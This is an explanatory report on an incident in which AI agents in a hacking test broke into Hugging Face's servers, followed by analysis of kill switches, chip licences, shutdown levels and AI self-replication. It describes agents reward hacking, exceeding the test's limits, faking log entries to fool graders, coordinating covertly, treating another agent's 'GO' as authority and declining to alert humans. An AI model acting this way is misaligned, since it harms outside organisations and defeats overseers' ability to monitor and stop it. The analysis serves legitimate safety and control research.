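In ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Within hours of setting up the new board, agents had found a way to produce the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

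OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and passed.

OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The two accounts are compatible. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, though the researchers had no time to check the classifications closely.

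OpenAI identifies four causes behind this motive. One is reward hacking that training had strengthened. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one of the internal model's training runs and found that probing of off-limits systems had increased during the run.

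The agents also had no way to give up on a task without failing it. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of them may have had no solution, since the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. An agent with such a task could fail or cheat, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed it, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

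The cooperation seems to have come from training too. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes for each other, and the rewards reinforced this. Over one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

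Finally, agents took on goals from one another. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead, though the sender had no authority to give it.

The evidence for these causes is uneven. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents on the board had usually been given impossible tasks, which supports the explanation that the agents had no safe exit. The scope they agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of training rests on the company's review of its own runs. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

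### The agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part. One described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." In another exchange, an agent proposed using email credentials it had found on a hacked system to ask a dataset's owner for access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first dropped the idea.

These scruples did little to limit the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. Wijk and colleagues searched all their records for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that there was no user to tell, or that reporting was not part of the task. Giving agents somewhere to report trouble would take little effort, but nothing in the incident shows that they would have used it.

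### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the system it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running at the time.

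That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the monitors had an advantage in this test, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve their detection of exactly this behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, responders had an alert and traced it to the right test, but let the run continue.

Outsiders also doubt how far such monitoring can be trusted. Kahn reports that Greenblatt complained that the AI models used to analyse the agents' records were often wrong and overconfident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals.

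Agents developed ways to make a log show a different command or result from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All were small, obvious trials, apparently aimed at the automatic scoring program rather than at people. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the outside researchers' finding, unless OpenAI and the researchers are referring to different logs. Either way, a kill switch that relies on such logs needs a second source of information that the agent cannot write to, such as a record of network traffic kept elsewhere.

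### The pause in training

OpenAI's broadest stop came after the attack had ended. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. Work on customer products continued.

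The incident was only part of the reason for OpenAI's new safeguards, which include a rule to pause activity if staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety framework. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

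The pause shows that a leading developer can stop part of its training for weeks. It is weaker evidence against Vermeer's doubt that companies have the incentive to use a switch, because OpenAI paused after the attack was public and several of its safety concerns had become urgent. In June, when no outsider knew anything was wrong, its staff left a single test running.

OpenAI has since built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with surrounding security systems as bait. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of trials and Astra in none. This is an improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident, but OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

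### What kind of accident it was

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Of the four versions of the accident claim, this case best supports the one about goals nobody chose. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents went well beyond the limits of the test in pursuit of a passing score.

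The case also strengthens the claim about separate systems causing harm together. The trading programs of 2010 only amplified each other's sales, whereas these agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They admit that this is hard to measure, and by 13 July the agents still had not found the general method they were seeking for fooling the scoring program. The gain came from pooling the work of agents that were already capable, not from a network becoming intelligent by itself. The case adds little to the claim about abilities arriving early, because OpenAI ran the test to find out how well its models could hack.

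OpenAI chose to train for persistence, to switch off safeguards during the tests and to continue after the June alert, so calling this an accident shouldn't suggest that nobody could have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection to the word "accident" applies here.

The test also differed greatly from ordinary use, because the assigned task was hacking and OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do something similar.

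It also does not show AI resisting shutdown. The agents repeatedly got around the barriers meant to contain them, but OpenAI's timeline records no attempt to prevent the shutdown on 19 July. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents noted that it had stopped working and waited. Others agreed to experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results might help the rest of the group. One agent that had promised to take part tried to put its experiment off for two hours, and its reasoning mentioned not wanting to waste its remaining working time. As Russell argued, an unfinished task can be reason enough to keep running, but for many of these agents the objective happened to favour stopping.

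## Choosing where to cut off a system that its operator still controls

Once OpenAI's staff decided to stop their agents in July 2026, they could end the test runs, cancel the agents' logins, disconnect the package store or turn off the machines. An operator who still controls the equipment usually has several such options. The best one is generally the narrowest that ends the harm, but it is hard to identify in a hurry unless someone has worked out the options beforehand.

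### Levels, owners and actions

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe each possible cut by its level, owner and action. The level is the part of the system where the cut happens, such as the network or the chips. The owner is whoever has technical control of that part, and may be neither the AI's developer nor the company using it. The action is what the owner does, and it can be targeted or broad. For example, a network's owner can block one address or disconnect many.

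The table applies this scheme to seven levels, from narrowest to broadest. The speeds are rough and assume that someone with access is at the controls.

| Level and action | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | What it leaves running | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request or agent: cancel the request or end the process | The company using the agent, or its software supplier | Seconds | Other instances, sub-agents, and tasks already scheduled or sent | Almost nothing |
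| Credentials and tools: revoke a key or remove a permission | Whoever runs the service that the key opens | Seconds, or until a temporary key expires | The model, which keeps producing output, and any access through other keys | Other programs that share the key |
| User account: suspend a customer | The company serving the model | Seconds to minutes | The customer's agents that run on other suppliers' models | Everything else the customer does with the model |
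| Model serving: withdraw one version | The company serving the model, and cloud companies that host it | Minutes to hours | Other versions, and copies held elsewhere | Every customer's work with that version |
| Network: block addresses or disconnect a site | The site's operator or its network provider | Seconds per connection | The model, and its access to anything inside the site | Other traffic on the same connection |
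| Chip: switch it off, slow it down or withhold a licence | The data-centre operator, or whoever issues the licence | Seconds to switch off, minutes to days for a licence to run out | Other chips, which may take over the work | Everything else on that chip |
| Data-centre power | The site's operator, or the electricity company for the grid supply | Seconds at the site, but possibly no effect from the grid while backup power lasts | Copies at other sites | Every customer in the building |

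Stopping a single agent does the least collateral damage, but the agent may not stay stopped. Server software commonly restarts stopped programs, so the operator may also have to disable the restart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing the shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning loop and giving operators a way to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the whole job.

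Revoking credentials can reach further, because an agent's sub-agents often work with access derived from its own. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), cancelling the original credential invalidates every credential derived from it, so the operator doesn't have to find each sub-agent. However, a service rejects a cancelled credential only after it receives notice of the cancellation. A credential that expires after fifteen minutes limits the damage if that notice never arrives. Neither revocation nor expiry affects a login that the agent found for itself, as OpenAI's agents did.

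A company that serves models to others has broader options. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines controls on models while they run, lists four: limiting how fast a customer can use the model, suspending the customer, retiring a model version and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform. It found four suppliers that offer some of these. The procedure for retiring a version includes a timetable and notice to customers, which suits a planned replacement better than an emergency.

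Disconnecting a site from the network can cut off the staff who manage it remotely, while the agent remains free to damage whatever is inside. Cutting grid power may not shut the site down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Someone at the site would have to shut off the batteries and generators too. The paper puts grid disconnection last on its ladder of responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

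Several of these switches usually belong to different organisations. Perez notes that the developer, the company using an agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. A shutdown plan therefore needs each owner's out-of-hours contact details.

### Collateral damage

An operator can limit a shutdown to its intended target only if it can tell that target apart from everything else. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models kept running, as Anthropic told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

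The outage lasted 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, treats it as an example of how blunt the government's tools are. The government was concerned about a technique Amazon researchers had found for getting past Fable 5's safeguards, not about the AI itself misbehaving.

The eventual remedy was much narrower. Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier acts on one request at a time and leaves other users alone, although it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company needed about two weeks to develop and test it. In an emergency, an operator that has not already built a suitable narrow cutoff must use a broad one.

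### Stop signals and keep-alive signals

Besides choosing the level, a designer has to decide whether the system keeps running when no message arrives. With a stop signal, it runs until someone tells it to stop, whereas a keep-alive signal has to keep arriving or the system stops. The keep-alive arrangement is also called a dead man's switch, because its original form triggers when the human operator can no longer act.

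The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* gives the example of a mechanical timer on the power supply to a cluster of AI chips. The timer breaks the circuit unless someone resets it. The post contrasts this with a tripwire, which misses any trouble that its designers did not anticipate.

A stop signal can fail because someone blocks it, the network is down, or the part that should act on it is the part that has gone wrong, as with Yue's typed orders to OpenClaw. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose a keep-alive design because nobody can reliably send an "off" message to chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

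A keep-alive signal has the opposite weakness, since anything that interrupts the messages stops healthy systems. Suppose each chip needs a message every minute and one message in a million fails to arrive. A chip would then stop by mistake about once every two years, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 14 mistaken stops a day. A single stopped chip can interrupt a training run that uses all of them. If a chip stopped only after missing three messages in a row, and failures were independent, mistaken stops would almost disappear, though a real stop would take up to about three minutes. Waiting for three missed messages would not help if the server sending them broke down, because every chip would miss them together, so an attacker who wanted to shut down a company's AI would target that server.

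The interval between messages determines both how fast a system stops and how long an outage it can survive. If each message lets a system run for time *T*, withholding the next one stops it within *T*, or after *T*/2 on average if the decision comes at a random moment. Any break in communication longer than *T* will also stop healthy systems. Nitzberg's proposal, which Hall reports, sets *T* at one minute. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give staff time to restore a broken connection. A chip with a day left on its licence would have kept running throughout the roughly 13 hours that OpenAI's agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's servers.

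A keep-alive signal can also fail by continuing when it should stop. If a program sends the signal automatically, whatever the AI is doing, the switch detects only the failure of that program. If a person has to confirm every minute, they will probably soon do it without looking. The signal has to depend on a real check, so the switch still relies on monitoring. If the monitor crashes, though, the system will stop.

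The two kinds of signal work well together. A stop signal can halt the system within seconds in an ordinary emergency, and a slower keep-alive signal provides a backup if the stop message doesn't arrive. How long the keep-alive period should be depends mostly on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. A company experimenting with a new agent can accept many mistaken stops, while a hospital can accept very few.

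### Licences built into chips

The most detailed plans for keep-alive signals concern chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) was genuine and up to date, and that the chip had a current operating licence where the rules required one. The licence would be a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically, and the module would block any chip that lacked a required licence.

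CNAS was mainly concerned with export controls and disabling chips smuggled into a forbidden country. A broader paper on governing AI through computing power followed in February 2024. Three Cambridge University institutes led it together with OpenAI and the research community GovAI, according to The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024).

HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes that paper's version of the licence. A small co-processor attached to the AI chip would hold a cryptographic certificate that a regulator might have to renew periodically. If a company let a model run out of control, the regulator could revoke the certificate. The paper also suggested that several outside regulators might have to approve certain training tasks before they could run. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches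 have been proposed by several academic institutions* quotes the paper's comparison with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Nitzberg's once-a-minute message would work on the same principle, but its purpose would be to interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. That requires a very short licence, whereas one that lasts for weeks can make smuggled chips useless.

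Petrie gives the most detailed circuit design. If a chip had a single security module, an attacker with physical access would only have to defeat that one, so Petrie would spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would control a simple operation essential to the chip, such as part of its addition or data routing.

When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block then checks the signature using a public key wired into the circuit and, if the signature is valid, increases its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working. An attacker can't reuse a recorded licence, because the random number is different each time.

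Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

The allowance counts operations, so an idle chip keeps it indefinitely. But the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. An operator could therefore cancel days of remaining permission by briefly cutting the power, and the chip would not work again until the issuer agreed. If someone could reach the power supply, they could stop the chip quickly instead of waiting for the allowance to run out.

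A chip without a licence can be slowed rather than stopped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme from RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, and compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features after the customer pays.

An operator in full control of a data centre has less need for these licences, because its staff can reach the chips and switch them off without any cryptography. Petrie calls direct physical control the most straightforward way to govern computing power. The licences become useful when staff cannot reach the chips, or when an intruder, human or AI, has taken over the software that manages them.

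### Objections to chip licences

HotHardware points out that a system that can disable every AI chip is an obvious target, and Petrie's analysis of possible attacks confirms that the threat is serious. An attacker could steal the issuer's secret key and license any chip forever, or destroy every copy of the key and disable the chips permanently. Petrie's remedies include keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

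Requiring more signatures means a thief must steal more keys, but it makes renewal less reliable. Suppose three organisations hold keys and each is available 99% of the time. Renewal succeeds 97% of the time if all three must sign and 99.97% of the time if any two are enough, and a thief still needs two keys. The two-signature rule also prevents any one organisation from stopping the chips by refusing to sign. If renewal messages were sent every minute, signing would have to be automatic, so the keys would sit on connected computers, where they are easier to steal.

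Attackers might also attack the chip itself. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these security features do not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed protection against such attackers, potentially including states, among its open challenges. This is a strong objection to relying on licences against a foreign government, but it matters less for stopping an AI agent, which would first need a person with a laboratory to carry out the attack.

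Chips already sold are harder to deal with. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and make, and longer to replace what is in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that older chips will keep working outside the scheme during a long transition, but argues that their share of the total will shrink. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates that add an early form of licence to chips before they are exported. These replies are reasonable for a policy meant to last decades, but they do little to address risks in the next two or three years.

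The scheme would be comprehensive only if every maker of advanced chips joined. CNAS argued that a small number of allied countries host the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries need to coordinate. That holds only as long as nobody outside the group learns to make comparable chips. A company that wants the switch just in its own data centre needs only its own supplier to take part.

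The suppliers have reasons to refuse. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, warned that the measures could impose considerable costs on American chipmakers and that customers would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. As an incentive, CNAS proposed that the government promise looser export rules to companies that added the security features. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) responded to the fear of abuse by saying that designs vary, and cited Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a good one. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Apple's module mostly protects a phone's owner against thieves, whereas a licence lets someone else disable a chip against its owner's wishes.

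The June withdrawal made Castro's second worry more concrete. According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, it increased Europe's desire for its own AI. But the US government cut off the affected customers without any special chips, so keeping licences out of the hardware would not remove Europe's fear of being cut off.

Ma and Forzani noted in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) that the mechanisms for enforcing chip licences were still largely policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build. CNAS had estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the features. If they had started in January 2024, the features would have been ready between mid-2025 and the start of 2028.

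Legislation has so far focused on the companies that run models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require these companies to maintain a technical ability to stop inference, which they can do in software. For the next few years, an operator planning a kill switch should therefore rely on credentials, serving controls and physical access, and treat chip licences as a possible later addition.

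### Slowing down and falling back

In engineering, graceful degradation means that a system loses some speed or functions but keeps the essential ones. A kill switch that works this way gives operators an option between doing nothing and stopping the system completely, which is useful when nobody is yet sure that anything is wrong.

Slowing a system gives people time to check what it is doing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets the rule that people or monitors must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the AI can carry it out. If they can't, an automatic control should slow the AI or hold back its output until the checks can keep up.

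Most operators would do this by limiting the number of requests. Ma and Forzani propose doing it inside the chip, where software cannot interfere. They object to shutting a chip down completely because that also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip, they restricted the fast memory shared by all its cores. When that memory took eight times as long to respond, a model's output speed fell by 80%, but it read its input almost as fast as before. Cutting the memory's capacity to an eighth mostly slowed the reading of input instead. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

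An 80% reduction in speed makes a job take five times as long. If the model's speed had been the only limit, OpenAI's agents would have needed 65 hours at Hugging Face instead of 13, leaving more than two extra days for someone to notice. But slowing a model does little to prevent quick damage. A model can delete a database by generating only a few words, which is almost as easy at one-fifth of its speed.

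Another approach limits the links between chips instead of the chips themselves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes such limits among the controls a data centre could apply. These limits would hinder large jobs spread over many chips, such as training runs, but leave small jobs largely unaffected.

Falling back to an earlier model keeps a service available while staff investigate the new one. This can happen automatically for a single request, as Anthropic's use of Opus 4.8 shows. Falling back works only if the operator has kept the earlier model ready to run and tested it on the same tasks. The earlier model may have the same fault, particularly if the fault lies in training methods that both models share. Changing the model may not help at all if the fault is in the surrounding software, as it apparently was when Yue's agent lost its instruction.

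### A faulty agent in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage its operating schedule. The agent can read the schedule and move bookings, and it has a sub-agent that texts patients. After a software update one night, the agent starts treating every unconfirmed operation as cancelled. By seven in the morning it has freed 60 slots, given 25 of them to other patients and queued 200 messages. The hospital also uses its account with the AI supplier to run a tool that drafts discharge letters.

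Feldgoise and colleagues offer useful questions for staff responding to an incident. Where does the incident come from? What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt it? Who owns that mechanism, and how can the staff reach them? How will the staff check that it worked?

The database records show that the changes come from the agent's own login. Ending the agent's process would be the narrowest cut, but the server might restart it, and the sub-agent might keep sending messages. Suspending the hospital's account would stop both agents, along with the discharge letters. Disconnecting the hospital from the internet could interrupt laboratory results, and withdrawing the model would affect customers unconnected to the fault.

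The best choice is to remove the agent's permission to change the schedule and the sub-agent's permission to send messages, while leaving both able to read. The hospital's own on-call technician can do this in under a minute. Queued messages are in a separate messaging service, so the technician has to pause that too. Afterwards the technician can end the two processes and disable the restart.

The timing within that minute also matters. Moving an operation takes two steps, removing the old booking and adding the new one, and a cut between them would leave a patient with no booking. Perez mentions that machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first. A controlled stop is better here, so the scheduling program gets ten seconds to finish or undo the change in progress before the permission is revoked. If the technician suspected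 that the agent was working against the hospital, an immediate cut would be safer, even though someone would have to repair the half-finished booking by hand.

To check that the stop worked, the technician tries a harmless change with the agent's login and confirms that the database rejects it. Watching the records for a few more minutes should show whether another program is making the same changes under a different name.

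After the stop, 60 operations are still wrongly cancelled. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the environment, here the hospital, responsible for reversing an agent's effects when necessary. Restoring last night's backup would erase any genuine bookings that receptionists have made since. It would also return the 25 reassigned slots to the original patients, but the new patients' needs may be more urgent, so doctors have to decide those cases.

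Meanwhile, the receptionists can book by telephone and enter changes themselves. The hospital could later restore the previous version of the agent, after testing it on a copy of the schedule. It should undo the whole update, including any new instructions and settings, because restoring only the older model might leave the fault in place.

All of this requires preparation. The agent needs its own login, because revoking one it shared with the receptionists' software would lock the receptionists out too. TechTarget advises heads of IT to consider asking for such controls in their contracts with AI suppliers, even before any law requires them. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, urges organisations to plan for a shutdown that disrupts their daily work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* goes further, saying that a deployment must never create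 dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. A hospital where nobody can still book an operation by hand has such a dependency, and its staff may hesitate to revoke the agent's login even as cancellations come in.

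## Stopping a system that has spread beyond its operator

The hospital's technician could stop the scheduling agent because the hospital controlled its login, the database and the messaging account. None of those controls works on a copy of the model that runs on someone else's machines. Vermeer told Hall that defenders could contain a system with existing security tools as long as they know where it is running. Defenders may not know where all the copies are once the system has spread.

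### How an operator's switch loses its reach

In the simplest case, someone steals a model's weights. The thief's copy will then keep running even if the developer shuts down all of its own instances. Only someone who controls the thief's chips, electricity or network can stop that copy, and if the thief is a government, it may control all of these itself.

A developer that publishes its model's weights voluntarily gives up the ability to shut the model down. It can take the file off its own site, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It also can't rely on the model to behave safely, because anyone can remove the safety training by training the model further, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A company that hosts a published model for customers can still switch off its own service, but nobody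 can switch off every copy.

An agent might also rent computers from a cloud company. The company could close the account in seconds, but it may see nothing odd about a customer who pays on time. If the agent had accounts with five companies, all five would have to act, probably without knowing about each other.

A system can also become hard to shut down without being copied anywhere. If enough people rely on it, the operator can still switch it off, but doing so would be too disruptive.

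### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting at Britain's foreign ministry, lists six properties that would make an AI system difficult to shut down in practice, leaving aside whether it would want to avoid shutdown. The last column of the table compares these properties with present systems.

| Property | How it defeats a switch | Remedy in the essay | Present systems |
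|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The harm is done before anyone can react | Build cautiously; faster shutdowns help a little | OpenAI's agents had finished their attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI knew of it |
| Imperceptibility | Nobody sees a reason to stop the system | Better tools for examining how a model works | Anthropic's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks |
| Robustness | No single part stops the whole when it fails | "Unclear" | Common by design, since companies run many instances and keep backup power |
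| Dependence | Stopping the system hurts people, who then object | Avoid relying on unproven systems, and plan for losing them | Growing as businesses hand over daily work |
| Defence | The system can threaten, persuade or retaliate | Secure weapons and computer networks | Little sign: OpenAI's timeline records no attempt by its agents to prevent the shutdown |
| Expansionism | The system grows faster than people can remove it | Protect the resources it would need | Seen in tests against easy targets |

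Enough of any one of the six could make a system very hard to unplug. The essay singles out expansionism because a population of copies also gains robustness and may grow unnoticed at first. But its author expects trouble soonest from dependence, which includes emotional attachment to AI companions as well as economic reliance.

Expansionism requires much more of an AI than robustness or dependence does. Those two will probably increase even if no AI ever tries to avoid being stopped, because developers want their services to survive faults and customers want services they can build on.

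### Whether models can keep themselves running

AISI divides surviving outside human control into four parts: getting the weights out, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines while evading recapture. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

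In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether an AI agent could break into a prepared server and leave a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% over a similar period, though GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and OpenAI models installed Qwen, a Chinese model with published weights, because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen models copying themselves succeeded in up to 33% of runs, and the most successful one needs only a single data-centre chip.

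In a separate demonstration, the same Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy produced the next, and the chain ran for 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction before the researchers ended it.

Such a chain grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before someone shuts it down. At a 33% success rate, a copy needs just over three attempts on average to make one successor. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so responders would have about three hours at most to shut down each copy. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. But if only one machine in a hundred were suitable and the copy spent an hour on each, it would need more than 300 attempts, or about twelve and a half days, so a ten-day response would be just fast enough to stop the growth.

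The real proportion is unknown, and the test conditions favoured the agent. The researchers told it which machine to attack, and each target had one simple flaw and no active defences. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough chips would be the main bottleneck.

The other recent evidence concerns agents inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make it highly robust. It adds that a large rogue deployment would not have withstood "a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down", in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's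 Gallery*.

METR expected the possible robustness to increase substantially within months and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The companies could withdraw without explanation, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support. Still, the July incident fits METR's judgement reasonably well. OpenAI's agents reached other companies' servers, but OpenAI could still stop them by ending the test runs on its own systems.

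### How remote the danger is

Sceptics can point out that a copy needs expensive hardware, someone to pay for it, and constant upkeep. If the weights of a leading model take up 5 terabytes, holding them in memory would take at least 63 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. At the $2.50 to $4 an hour per chip that Air and colleagues' figures imply, running one copy would cost between $1.4 million and $2.2 million a year. The copy would also need fast connections between the chips, and a cloud company would probably notice if the bill were paid with a stolen card. Without human helpers, the copy couldn't replace chips that break.

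The smaller Qwen model avoids much of this. It runs on one chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, and it might fit on a good home computer. Money may not be much of an obstacle, since AISI found models better at obtaining it than at keeping a copy running. If an agent paid for its computing honestly, stopping it would mean checking every customer who rents a powerful machine. Criminals or governments could also supply the hardware and do the upkeep, because they have their own reasons to release self-copying agents.

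These replies make a persistent nuisance quite plausible, but they don't make an escaped, world-threatening AI much more likely. So far, a model that can hide on one rented chip is weaker than one that needs a room full of chips, and defenders can use the larger model. The gap could change, though. The small Qwen model already outperformed the previous year's leading models on Air and colleagues' test.

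It is also uncertain whether AI systems would try to replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues mention a study in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves under pressure, but AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not have a lasting drive to replicate, but warn that training agents for longer tasks could produce one.

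### RAND's options of last resort

Scribner reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what a government could try if such a system had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone at short notice, so he excludes more local steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres.

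**Electromagnetic pulse.** The United States could explode nuclear warheads in space to create pulses that cause sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. One explosion produces a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be particularly well shielded.

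The attack could cripple the electricity and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while the AI might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the necessary conditions would ever be met at the same time.

**Shutting down the internet.** This would aim to stop copies from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

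- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- The operators of the domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses, could shut down its 13 root servers. Nine of the twelve operators are American, so this may be the more practical choice. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numeric addresses directly.
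- Crews could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the landing points of undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private and satellite links would remain, so the AI would be slowed rather than cut off.

Any of these measures would seriously damage finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure. They would also not remove the copies already running, which responders would have to find and shut down without using the internet.

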